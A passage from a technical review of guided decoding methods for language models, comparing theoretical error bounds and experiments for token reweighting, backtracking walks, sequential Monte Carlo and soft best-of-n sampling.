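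The second counterexample, in which the value estimate lags by one token, works without a bias towards any token. The target consists of independent binary tokens that equal 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, while the decoder writes uniform bits. The optimal score is log((1 + e)/2) = 0.620 and the decoder's score is 0.5. Dividing the difference by β = 1/H gives the 0.12 nats per token mentioned earlier. The ratio of estimated to correct value differs by a factor of e between the two candidates. The tighter limit for that spread is 1/8 of a nat per token, so a one-token lag causes nearly the largest loss possible for an error of its size.

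### Estimates that are consistent with themselves

Both flawed estimates violate the recursion for soft values, which relates the value of each prefix to the values of its one-token extensions. In the three-token example, the average of exp(V̂/β) over these extensions is 1 + ε/2 times the correct value for the prefix, but exp(V̂/β) at the prefix is either 1 or 1 + ε times that value.

If an estimate obeys the recursion everywhere, errors do not build up. The estimate is then the exact soft value for the reward it assigns to complete responses, and token reweighting samples exactly from the target for that reward. The only remaining error comes from the difference between that reward and the original one on complete responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance to the original target is then at most √(2 log κ), with no factor of H.

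One way to get such an estimate is to train a copy of the reference model and use the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. This is the logit-difference construction again, with the guide trained from the same model it steers. Rohatgi and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for reports that these implicit values guide token choices better than separately trained value networks. However, the guarantee depends on how well the copy is trained. If the tuned copy is slightly off at every token, its log-ratio for a whole response is off by the sum of those errors, and κ then grows with length.

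Consistency can also hold approximately. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the Bellman error, the largest factor by which an estimate departs from the recursion in a single step, which can be a token or a whole sentence. If that factor is at most 1 + ε and the final reward is exact, token reweighting over T steps stays within a total variation distance of 2Tε from the target.

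Zhu and Lu conclude that this simple decoder makes no meaningful progress towards the target once the Bellman error ε exceeds 1/(2T), but an upper bound on the distance cannot establish this. In the three-token example with T = 100 and a relative value error of 0.1, the Bellman error is 0.05, ten times their threshold, yet the actual distance is 0.19.

Their lower bound is a stronger result. It covers any algorithm that can sample next tokens and query the value estimate, and that returns only responses it has sampled token by token. To get within 1/3 of the target on every problem with Bellman error ε, such an algorithm needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For ε = 0.1, that expression is about 575 at T = 100 and 4 × 10^27 at T = 1,000. It grows exponentially because a 10% inconsistency at each step allows the estimate at the start of the response to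 be wrong by a factor of 1.1^T. Efficient algorithms exist when the estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth at every prefix.

### Backtracking

One of them is VGB, which Rohatgi and colleagues built to tolerate exactly the errors in their two examples. It generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling the solutions of combinatorial problems. Think of all prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and complete responses at the leaves. VGB starts at the root and repeats the following steps:

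1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix.
2. Otherwise, give each one-token extension a weight of π_ref(token | prefix) exp(V̂(extension)/β), and give deletion of the last token a weight of exp(V̂(prefix)/β).
3. Pick one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

Without the option to delete, VGB would be token reweighting. With it, errors in V̂ at incomplete responses no longer affect the distribution over complete responses, provided that the algorithm uses the true reward at complete responses. The link between a prefix and its extension has weight π_ref(extension) exp(V̂(extension)/β), where π_ref(extension) is the probability of the whole extended prefix. VGB moves along links in proportion to these weights, so it spends time at each point of the tree in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there. A complete response y has only one link,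 and its weight, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), is the target probability of y up to a constant factor.

The delayed value is useless for choosing a token but still good enough for deciding whether to keep it, so the walk can correct earlier choices. When the walk moves from a prefix in the middle of the tree, it deletes the last token half the time with exact values. With delayed values, it deletes the last token in 65% of moves if that token is a 0 and in 41% if it is a 1.

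The walk's running time does depend on the value errors. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that after roughly H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring constants and further logarithms, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and that the response's distribution is then within δ of the target in total variation. If the walk stops at an unfinished prefix, the algorithm starts again. The total is of order H³, which a known modification of the walk reduces to H². At H = 100 and ε = 1, the formula gives 160,000 steps per run and up to 1,600 runs on average, or up to about 260 million steps for a 100-token response. Because the dependence on δ is logarithmic, each further tenfold cut in the error adds only a fixed number of steps. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete response it reaches, which takes far fewer steps, but the theorem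 does not cover this version.

A second theorem does not assume an exact final reward or a uniform limit on the error. It requires only that the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ (on the exponential scale) each average at most 1 + ε under the target. It gives a weaker guarantee: for all but a fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB produces a response at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times as often as the target does. With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 1/192,000. The result rules out the exponential losses of token reweighting, but it does not imply a small objective gap.

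Zhu and Lu instead correct token reweighting with the Metropolis–Hastings method. Their sampler proposes a complete response by reweighting a pool of candidates at each step, and records the normalizers. These account for the decoder's departure from the target, so the sampler can use them to compute how much too often it proposes each response. It uses this calculation to decide whether to accept the new response or keep the old one. For a Bellman error of order 1/T, the required computation grows as T³ and again only logarithmically in the desired accuracy.

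### Sequential Monte Carlo

VGB and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler work through one response at a time, each step depending on the one before. SMC spends its computation in parallel. In the version that Golowich and colleagues analyse, N particles go through H steps of the extending, weighting and resampling described earlier, and each step adds one token or one block of tokens. They prove that the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most

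H √(C_act (1 + χ²) / N)

H is the number of steps and N is the number of particles. C_act, the action-level coverage, is the largest ratio between the target's and the reference model's probability for any next step after any prefix. It limits how often the reference model fails to propose steps that are likely under the target. In the three-token example, C_act is 1.5 because the token "a" has probability 1/2 under the target and 1/3 under the reference model.

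The last quantity, χ², measures the error of the value estimate. At each length, the estimate implies a distribution over prefixes, proportional to π_ref(prefix) exp(V̂/β), and χ² is the largest chi-square divergence, over all lengths, between the target's distribution over prefixes and this one. Golowich and colleagues show that the divergence at each length equals the average of the ratio exp(V̂/β)/exp(V/β) under the target, times the average of the inverse ratio, minus 1. Multiplying exp(V̂/β) by the same constant for every prefix of a given length therefore leaves χ² unchanged. For the three-token example, χ² is 0.002 at ε = 0.1, and for the delayed value it is 0.21. Neither grows with length, so SMC needs only polynomially many particles in these cases, while the distance between token reweighting and the target grows without limit.

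The proof uses the product of the average weights from all the steps, which is an unbiased estimate of the partition function Z (given the right starting value). If that estimate never varied, SMC would sample exactly from the target. The estimate's average absolute error, divided by 2Z, is an upper limit on the total variation distance. Each step adds at most √(C_act(1 + χ²)/N) to the relative error, and summing over steps gives the factor of H. Golowich and colleagues work with absolute errors because the variance can grow exponentially with length, as it does for a running estimate in one of their constructions even though the χ² errors stay below 2.

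SMC has an error even when the values are exact. In the example used to show this, the reference model writes random bits, and each 1 multiplies the value by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, a 1 has probability 2/3 under the target. SMC with N particles compares each particle's new token with the tokens the other particles happened to draw, which lowers the probability of a 1 by about 0.15/N. With 32 particles and 100 tokens, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.04. The general upper bound for this case is 20, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

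Golowich and colleagues remove the interference with a variant that repeatedly extends a randomly chosen particle and keeps the extension with probability proportional to its weight, until it has kept N extensions. The bound on its error is the sum of the √χ² errors over all steps, divided by √N, so this error is zero when the values are exact. They also wrap ordinary SMC in an outer loop that accepts or rejects each whole run according to that run's estimate of Z. If the value estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value everywhere, this version's error shrinks exponentially as N grows, much as VGB's does with more steps, but each run still makes its language model calls in H parallel rounds.

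No method of this family can keep N constant as responses get longer. Golowich and colleagues call a particle method myopic if it never uses scores from later steps to decide which particles to keep at an earlier one. They prove that, for sufficiently long responses, any myopic method with log H/(4 log log H) particles or fewer fails on some problem with C_act = 2 and value estimates within a factor of e³, about 20. Failure means that the method has a probability below H^(−1/5) of producing a response from some set that has at least half of the target's probability. The threshold grows very slowly with H. It is below one particle at H = 1,000 and reaches two only at about 200 billion steps. The result is therefore mainly of qualitative interest, as it shows that myopic methods need more particles for longer responses when values are imperfect, whereas one particle is enough with perfect values.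 It is not known whether the true requirement is closer to log H or to the H² of the upper bound.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n scores only complete responses, so its only error comes from the limited number of samples. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the bound

KL(target, sampler) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(r/β) under the reference model, its standard deviation divided by its mean. The argument starts from the exact probability of returning y. This is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times the average of 1/A, where A is the mean of exp(r/β) over a batch of n samples that includes y. Jensen's inequality allows replacing the average of 1/A by one over the average of A. A second use of the inequality, when averaging the log-ratio over the target, gives the result. The bound concerns the forward KL, so it does not limit the objective gap directly.

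In the four-response example at β = 1, the four exponentials have a mean of 3.456 and a mean square of 17.59, so CV² = 17.59/3.456² − 1 = 0.473. For n = 2, the bound is log(1.236) = 0.212 nats, and the actual forward KL is 0.074 nats.

The paper also wrongly argues that 1/n is the true rate of convergence. In its example with two responses, it calculates a divergence of exactly CV²/n, which contradicts its own theorem because it is larger than log(1 + CV²/n). For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, at β = 1, direct calculation gives a forward KL of 0.111, 0.030 and 0.007 nats for n = 1, 2 and 4, falling roughly fourfold with each doubling. The total variation distance falls as 1/n and the KL as 1/n², so the bound holds but becomes increasingly loose as n grows.

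Stronger steering requires more samples because it increases CV. For rewards between 0 and 1, CV² can be as large as sinh²(1/(2β)), which grows like exp(1/β)/4. The table gives this worst case and an easier one, a 0-or-1 reward that equals 1 for 10% of the reference model's samples. In both cases, n is the number of samples at which the bound falls to 0.1 nats.

| β | Worst-case CV² | n needed | CV² at 10% success | n needed |
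|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 14 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 126 | 6.4 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 5,506 | about 52,000 | 9.0 | 86 |
| 0.05 | 121 million | 1.2 billion | 9.0 | 86 |

With a 10% success rate, the number of samples needed levels off as β shrinks, because CV² cannot exceed (1 − p)/p for a success probability of p. The worst case at β = 0.1 is a success rate of about one in 22,000. A small β therefore requires many samples only when high-reward responses are rare. For any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound guarantees a KL of at most 0.1 nats with 1,000 samples if β is at least 0.17.

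Response length can increase CV² even more. If the reward is a sum over independent tokens, 1 + CV² is a product with one factor per token. That factor is 1.21 for the binary strings in the delay example, so CV² is about 250 million at 100 tokens. Rejection sampling, which draws whole responses and accepts each with probability proportional to exp(r/β), can sample the target essentially exactly. But the number of draws it needs grows with the largest ratio of target to reference probability, which is 3 × 10^16 for these 100-token strings.

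### What the constants are worth on a real model

The general bounds are loose, as the table shows for the three-token example with a value error of 10% and 100 tokens. In this case, token reweighting ends up 0.19 from the target.

| Decoder and bound | Upper limit on total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Token reweighting, H√(2 log κ), Rohatgi and colleagues | 43.7 |
| Token reweighting, 2Tε, Zhu and Lu | 10 |
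| Token reweighting, √H log κ / 2 | 0.48 |
| SMC with 32 particles, Golowich and colleagues | 21.7 |
| SMC with 1.5 million particles, same bound | 0.10 |

Any limit above 1 is vacuous. For SMC, the limit drops below 1 only when N exceeds H² C_act (1 + χ²). With 32 particles, that allows at most five steps, even if the values are exact and the reference model already matches the target. Treating a sentence as one step reduces H but raises C_act, since the target can favour a particular sentence far more strongly than any single word. Zhu and Lu's particle count grows as 1/δ instead of 1/δ², where δ is the desired accuracy, but it contains the factor L⁶, where L is the largest factor by which the exponential of the estimated value changes in one step. For L = 2, 100 steps, a Bellman error of 0.01 and a distance of 0.1, their formula requires about 12 million particles.

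The √H bound is the only one for token reweighting that gives useful numbers at realistic lengths, but guaranteeing a small distance with it requires a very accurate value network. A distance of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens requires log κ of about 0.006. At β = 0.1, the soft value estimate must then always be within 0.0006 of the true value, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

Nobody can check such a condition on a language model, because κ, L and the Bellman error are all maxima over every possible prefix. Testing a sample of prefixes gives only a lower bound on κ. C_act has the same problem, and Golowich and colleagues call it "essentially impossible to compute". One token with a reference probability of one in a million and a target probability of 1% is enough to raise C_act to 10,000. Golowich and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which rare violations add a small error instead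 of invalidating the bound. In experiments they replace C_act with KL(target, reference) divided by the length, an average that gives little information about the extremes.

The χ² error is in principle easier to estimate because it is an average, but estimating it still requires samples from the target and correct soft values, and a few prefixes with extreme ratios dominate the average. Golowich and colleagues found the variance too high even in a task designed to make both the samples and the soft values available, so they estimated a KL divergence there instead. They also report that the χ² values in these experiments were much larger than the number of particles. The bound then exceeds H, but SMC still benefited from the value estimates.

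Value networks usually learn by minimizing squared error on the reference model's own responses. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that neither a small mean squared error in the soft value nor a small average relative error under the reference model is enough for any efficient algorithm to guarantee useful samples. The errors that matter are those on prefixes common under the target, and with strong steering the training data may contain hardly any of these prefixes.

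Soft best-of-n has the constant that is easiest to use in practice. Its worst-case bound depends only on β, n and the range of the reward, all of which a user knows in advance. The sharper bound needs CV, which can be estimated from the reference model's samples and their rewards. However, when the true CV is large, the estimate can be far too low without any sign of error. The CV² computed from m samples cannot exceed m − 1, so 1,000 samples cannot produce an estimate as high as a true value of 5,506. If the sample misses the rare responses that dominate exp(r/β), both the estimate and the resulting bound will be too small.

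## Tests in which the target is known

A few groups have built tasks in which the target is easy to sample by another method, which is not the case with an ordinary reward. They can then measure how a decoder's error depends on the guide, the reference model and the number of samples.

### Steering from one prompt to another

Golowich and colleagues use the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for both distributions. The reference is the model under one prompt, and the target is the model under a different prompt. If M(y | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to response y, the reward that connects the two is a log-ratio:

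r(y)/β = log M(y | target prompt) − log M(y | reference prompt)

Multiplying the reference by exp(r/β) gives exactly the model under the target prompt, so Z = 1 and r/β is the log ratio of the target probability to the reference probability. The same log ratio computed on a prefix is the exact soft value divided by β. Experimenters can therefore compute the correct guide and draw as many correct samples as they like, although the task doesn't require guided decoding because the model can simply be given the target prompt.

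Golowich and colleagues measure sampling error by comparing average log-probabilities. For each of the two prompts and each position in the response, they average the model's log-probability of the token there, once over SMC's outputs and once over samples from the target. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between these averages. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, but it can also be zero if they differ, because it compares only averages. It is never smaller than the difference in expected reward between SMC and the target, divided by β, since the reward is a difference of these log-probabilities. They chose such a weak measure partly because they used too few particles for SMC to come close to the target in distribution, even on this task. The experiments can therefore show what makes the error larger or smaller, but not that SMC gets close to the target.

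To study coverage, they kept the guide exact and varied the target. The reference prompt asks for a short story, and the target prompts ask for the same story in other styles, such as a news article. With 32 particles and 32 tokens, the error rose clearly with the KL divergence of the target from the reference, both on these prompts and on four other sets. However, some of this correlation is built into the measure. With a single particle, SMC samples the reference model, and the measured error is at least KL(reference, target) + KL(target, reference). A decoder that did no steering would therefore show the same trend. Dividing SMC's error by that of the unsteered model on the same prompts would better show how much coverage matters to SMC itself.

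The test of value errors avoids this problem, because the reference and target prompts are identical and the correct policy is not to steer. The guide wrongly favours prefixes typical of one of 50 styles. Its distortion of exp(V/β) at token h of H is

(M(prefix | styled prompt) / M(prefix | target prompt))^(α(1 − h/H))

which fades to 1 at the last token, so that the final reward is exact. In the main experiment H is 64, α is 2 and there are 32 particles. The guide's error, measured as a KL divergence at token 32, had a correlation of 0.81 with SMC's sampling error, and so accounted for about two thirds of the variation between guides. Golowich and colleagues warn that their estimate of this divergence includes a noisy normalizer, and report similar results without it. At token 32 the exponent is exactly 1, which makes the true normalizer 1 as well, so leaving it out is correct. Other prompts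 and a weaker distortion (α = 1) gave similar results.

All of the error in this test comes from resampling on misleading scores. With a single particle, the guide would have no effect and the samples would follow the target exactly. More particles help when steering is needed. On 50 sets of prompts with imperfect guides, the error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128. SMC also had a lower error than best-of-n and token reweighting.

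### Brackets, test cases and other valid strings

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB, their backtracking decoder, on tasks where each response is either valid or invalid. The target is the reference model restricted to valid responses. If valid responses earn a reward of 1 and others 0, the KL-regularized target approaches this distribution as β goes to zero. They aimed to measure distributional accuracy, meaning how well the outputs match the target's proportions and not only whether they are valid, but the measure differed from task to task.

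A full divergence could be estimated only on the smallest task, the three-token task from the theory, in which the decoder must avoid the letter c. The strings had 5 to 10 tokens, and the value networks were trained on 500 to 10,000 reference samples. The target is uniform over at most 1,024 strings, so it was feasible to draw ten samples per possible string and compute the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the target. VGB had a lower divergence than token reweighting, and its advantage grew with string length. The absolute values are slightly too high, since even a perfect sampler would score about 0.05 nats with ten samples per string.

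A task closer to real text used a small transformer trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets (a Dyck grammar). Each string has 32 brackets, and 80% of the brackets in the training data are square. The decoder had to complete a prefix of only round brackets, which is unusual for the model, and without guidance only 2.8% of completions were valid. The baselines were blockwise best-of-n and blockwise rejection sampling, which draws several candidate blocks and picks one with probability proportional to its estimated value. Each decoder generated 3,000 completions. The table shows selected results, with steps as a rough measure of computation.

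| Decoder | Candidates | Block length | Steps | Valid | Distinct valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token reweighting | – | – | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise best-of-n | 8 | 1 | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise best-of-n | 32 | 1 | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| Blockwise best-of-n | 32 | 8 | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Blockwise rejection sampling | 32 | 4 | 544 | 64.5% | 140 |
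| Blockwise rejection sampling | 32 | 8 | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | – | – | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | – | – | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Blockwise best-of-n matched VGB's accuracy only when its outputs were repetitive. In the most extreme case, all of its valid outputs were the same string. Blockwise rejection sampling produced varied outputs but was never more than 69.3% accurate. VGB was both accurate and varied. However, the number of distinct strings does not measure closeness to the target. It rises with accuracy, because a decoder with more valid outputs has more chances to produce a new one, and it ignores how often each string appears. Rohatgi and colleagues also left the target out of this comparison, so it is unclear how many distinct strings a perfect sampler would have produced.

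A second bracket experiment compares the decoders with the target directly. For 12 unusual prefixes, Rohatgi and colleagues drew valid completions by rejection sampling, then made a histogram of how often an opening bracket appeared at each position. For every prefix, VGB's histogram was closer to the target's than token reweighting's was, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. The histogram does not distinguish round from square brackets, so a decoder could use the two types in the wrong proportions and still match the target.

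Speeding up the walk with momentum, which makes VGB less likely to reverse direction, removed this advantage. In the first experiment, momentum cut the number of steps about fivefold and slightly raised accuracy. In the second, VGB with momentum had about the same histogram error as token reweighting. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between speed and distributional accuracy. The stopping rule could also be responsible. Momentum doesn't change the distribution that the walk settles into, but both versions stop at the first complete response, usually before the walk has settled.

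VGB's advantage was smaller on Python test cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a test for a function that appends an item to a list, in at most 32 tokens. The list lengths in VGB's test cases matched the target better, with a histogram error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 for token reweighting, a difference of about two standard errors. The two decoders were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of distinct test cases, and both were less varied than the target. VGB's advantage in the share of valid outputs disappeared when the value network's input was the language model's internal state at the last token only, instead of an average over all tokens so far.

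Rohatgi and colleagues' other two tasks don't measure closeness to the target. In one, the value network has trouble learning whether a block of bits is acceptable until one token later, much like the one-token lag in the theory. Token reweighting passes each block with probability 1/2, so it completes ten blocks about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB found valid strings faster. In the other, the model writes a sentence without the letter e. Masking forbidden tokens produced misspellings such as "hamburgars". VGB's sentences were more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini and more probable under a larger model. High probability doesn't establish closeness, however, because a decoder that always returned the most probable valid sentence would score even better.

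### The price of knowing the answer

The target is available in these tests only because it can be sampled another way, which makes them unlike the problems guided decoding is meant to solve. In the second bracket experiment, rejection sampling from the reference model took an average of 604 steps per valid string, compared with 416 for VGB, so about 45% more steps would have given exact samples without a value network. Rejection sampling was practical because the experimenters chose prefixes on which the reference model succeeds 1% to 10% of the time.

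The outputs are also short, with 17 tokens in the bracket completions and at most 64 in the stories. The theoretical differences between decoders concern how errors grow over hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a decoder that works well in these tests could still fail on longer outputs.

The rewards in these tests are less prone to errors than a reward model trained on human preferences, which can give high scores to strange responses that the reference model almost never writes. At small β, those responses dominate the target. In the prompt-switching task, a response with a high reward is always likely under another prompt for the same language model. The bracket and Python rewards are exact checks with no errors to exploit. The tests also don't vary β. In the prompt-switching task, halving β with the same reward would square the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two prompts,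 and in general no prompt produces the resulting distribution.

### Mathematics, where a worse guide gave better answers

Mathematics problems allow much longer outputs and a realistic guide, but the target is then hard to sample. Golowich and colleagues steered a small Qwen2.5 model with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. Their target was the reference model restricted to correct solutions. They tested SMC and best-of-n on Math500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, running each method 100 times per problem with 32 samples per run. Solutions could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and SMC resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens.

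SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems, and more accurate on most problems from AIME, a harder high-school competition. This is stronger evidence than a higher average, which SMC could have even if it did worse on many problems. It is not evidence of accurate sampling, however, because in this comparison SMC returned the highest-scoring finished solution instead of drawing one according to the weights.

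For ten of the Math500 problems, Golowich and colleagues then varied how sharply the guide separates good from bad prefixes, and recorded the accuracy of a randomly chosen particle. They controlled the sharpness by raising the guide's odds of correctness to a power λ, the inverse temperature. Two prefixes with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 at λ = 1 differ by a factor of 2, but at λ = 3 their scores differ by a factor of about 10.6. A larger χ² error in the SMC bound often came with higher accuracy, although the bound suggests that settings with a smaller error should work better.

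Golowich and colleagues suspect that a sharper guide is better at removing incorrect partial solutions but also removes some correct ones. Missing a whole class of correct solutions makes the χ² error very large, but does not reduce accuracy as long as another correct solution survives. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that a problem has ten correct solutions, equally likely under the target. One decoder is wrong half the time but, when it is right, returns all ten equally often. The other is always right, but returns one solution 91% of the time and each of the others 1%.

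| Decoder | Accuracy | Total variation distance | χ²(target, decoder) | KL(decoder, target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half wrong, evenly spread | 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | infinite |
| Always right, concentrated | 100% | 0.81 | 8.0 | 1.80 |

Total variation and χ² are both smaller for the decoder that is wrong half the time, while the reverse KL, and with it the objective gap, is smaller for the accurate one. Whether closeness is a good proxy for usefulness therefore depends on the divergence used. A small total variation distance does guarantee high accuracy on these problems, because the target is always correct. At a distance of 0.1, for example, at least 90% of answers are correct, but a decoder can be highly accurate without being that close.

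Another, simpler explanation for the result is that increasing λ changed the distribution to which SMC converges. In the theory, SMC uses the true reward at the last step. A decoder solving a mathematics problem doesn't have access to the right answer, so the process reward model has to score the finished solution too. With many particles, SMC would then converge to the reference model reweighted by that score. Increasing λ would move this limit towards solutions that the process reward model scores as almost certainly correct, which could raise accuracy on its own.

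The evidence is further limited because Golowich and colleagues compared accuracy with the guide's error, not with the distance between SMC's solutions and the target. That distance is at least the share of wrong answers, so a sharper guide that raised accuracy might even have brought the output closer to the target. Golowich and colleagues also relied on an empirical estimate of χ², which had been too noisy to use in the prompt-switching task.

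### When closeness is useful

For many tasks, the exact distribution doesn't matter to the user. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish producing one valid string from sampling valid strings in the right proportions, and note that one good sample is often enough for a proof or a program. Their paper, *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, is the source of Rohatgi and colleagues' bracket and Python tasks. Their decoder doesn't preserve the proportions, because when a verifier rejects a prefix, the decoder erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the reference model's most probable ones. They found that this greedy repair raises accuracy, although it moves the output towards a few likely strings.

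Sampling from the target can help even someone who cares only about reward. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with strings of H random bits. A string that starts with 1 earns a small reward, 2^(1−H/2). A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros and 0 otherwise. The target weights each string by its reward. For H = 20, the average reward is 1/512 after a first bit of 1 and 1/1,024 after a first bit of 0. Beam search keeps only the prefixes with the highest average reward, so even with 512 beams and exact averages, it discards every string that starts with 0 and gets a reward of only 1/512. Sampling from the target gives an expected reward of at least 1/3.

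*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign that being closer to the target goes with better performance in practical tasks. Loula and colleagues used SMC to generate data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, with guides such as grammar checks and test runs of unfinished code. When they compared methods on the same problem, the ones that performed best also had a smaller estimated KL divergence from the target. They attribute the gains to better approximation.

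Some of this agreement comes from the tasks, because an output that breaks a hard constraint usually fails the task and also makes KL(decoder, target) infinite. The better methods also had more information, since the simpler ones left out the compute-intensive checks. Golowich and colleagues, by contrast, changed only how sharply the decoder used a fixed set of scores, which may be why the guide with the larger error could give the better answers.

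## Estimating the divergence from the target on language models

With an ordinary reward, nobody knows Z, and there is usually no second way to sample from the target. Experimenters can still estimate a decoder's divergence from the target, but the quality of their estimate of Z or their supply of exact samples limits the accuracy of the result.

### What each direction requires

For one prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the decoder returns response y, and define the weight of that response as

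w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

If the decoder matched the target, every response would have the same weight, Z. Substituting the formula for the target into the two KL divergences gives

KL(q, π*) = log Z − E_q[log w]

KL(π*, q) = E_π*[log w] − log Z

Estimating the reverse KL, on the first line, requires responses sampled from the decoder, along with their rewards and their probabilities under both the decoder and the reference model. Estimating the forward KL, on the second line, requires exact samples from the target, with the same rewards and probabilities computed for each. Both estimates also require log Z.

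A decoder's own samples show which responses it produces too often, but missed modes raise the reverse KL only through log Z. Suppose a decoder returns only responses that together hold 1% of the target's probability, in exactly the right proportions. These responses all have the same weight, 0.01 Z, so the samples look perfect even though the reverse KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The forward KL is infinite, and almost any exact sample from the target would reveal the missing responses, because the decoder gives it probability zero.

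The average of log w under the decoder equals J/β, so ranking two decoders on the same prompt and target doesn't require estimating Z. In the four-response example, best-of-2's average is 0.217 higher than the reference model's, so it is 0.217 nats closer to the target, but calculating its actual distance of 0.023 nats requires log Z. Ranking decoders by forward KL doesn't require Z either. Given a set of exact target samples, the decoder that assigns them the higher average log-probability is closer.

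Adding the two formulas also cancels log Z. The sum, known as the symmetrized KL, is E_π*[log w] − E_q[log w], so someone with enough exact samples from π* can measure it without estimating Z.

Each of these averages is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the simple estimate, an average of log-ratios over samples, can be negative even though a KL divergence never is. For best-of-2 in the four-response example, an estimate from a single response is negative half the time.

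### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao and colleagues bound log Z from below and above. The simplest version draws K responses from the decoder and averages their weights. This average, Ẑ, is an unbiased estimate of Z for any K. (*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the distribution obtained by normalizing the weights is biased for any finite number of samples.) Because the logarithm is concave, the mean of log Ẑ over many runs is a lower bound on log Z. For the upper bound, the experimenter replaces one of the K responses with an exact target sample and again averages log Ẑ. The exact sample tends to have a high weight, which pushes the average above log Z.

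To see why the bounds also measure closeness, compare two procedures that produce K responses and mark one of them:

- Procedure A draws all K from the decoder and marks one with probability proportional to its weight.
- Procedure B puts an exact target sample in a random position, marks it, and fills the other positions from the decoder.

For any outcome, the probability under B divided by the probability under A is Ẑ/Z. The gap between log Z and the lower bound is therefore KL(A, B), and the gap between the upper bound and log Z is KL(B, A). The marked response is the sampler's output under A and an exact target sample under B, and discarding the unmarked responses cannot increase the KL divergence in either direction. Each gap is therefore at least as large as the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target in one direction, and the difference between the bounds is at least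 as large as the symmetrized KL.

The argument also applies to SMC if the outcome includes every token and every resampling choice. Ẑ is then the product of the average weights at each step. In the run for the upper bound, at least one copy of the exact sample is kept in every round of resampling, while the other particles are resampled as usual. Both bounds hold however bad the guide is, but they are far apart when the guide is bad.

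The next table gives the bounds for the four-response example when the candidates come from the reference model. In this case, the sampler is soft best-of-n with n = K. The true log Z is 1.240.

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference | Actual symmetrized KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.357 | 0.243 | 0.149 |

With a single response (K = 1), the difference between the bounds equals the symmetrized KL divergence. For larger K, it overstates the divergence by a growing factor, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/K while the actual divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/K². At K = 100, the difference is about 0.005 nats and the actual divergence is about 0.00005 nats. A small difference therefore proves that the sampler is close to the target, but the sampler may also be close when the difference is large.

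Golowich and colleagues cite this looseness as a reason for not using the method, but Z is 1 in their prompt-switching task, so the average of −log Ẑ would have given an upper bound on the reverse KL without any exact samples. The formulas above also work for any decoder whose output probabilities can be computed, and Zhao and colleagues apply them to policies trained with PPO. Golowich and colleagues therefore overstate their other objection, that the method applies only to SMC and so cannot compare SMC with other decoders.

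### Where the exact samples came from

Zhao and colleagues chose targets that they could sample exactly, though slowly. In two of their three main tasks, a classifier gives the probability a(y) that a response y has some property, and the target is the reference model reweighted by a(y). This corresponds to a reward of log a(y) with β = 1. Responses drawn from the reference model and accepted with probability a(y) are exact samples from the target.

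Exact samples are easy to get for the third task, infilling. The decoder writes 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation, and the target is the reference model's distribution over those 15 tokens given the continuation. If the reference model writes 25 tokens from scratch, the first 15 are an exact sample for the task defined by the last 10. This method comes from earlier work on testing Monte Carlo methods. It yields one exact sample per continuation, and the experimenter can't choose the continuation.

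A preliminary experiment tested the bounds on a very rare event. TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for 10 tokens, and the target kept only continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Drawing one exact sample by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When the candidates came from the reference model without resampling, the runs generally contained no toxic continuation, and the lower bound was near −36. That value only reflects the 10^−16 that Zhao and colleagues added to every weight to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With resampling guided by a learned estimate of the soft value, the bounds eventually met. When the same estimate also reweighted the next-token probabilities, they met with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling made no further difference.

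### Toxic stories, bad reviews and missing text

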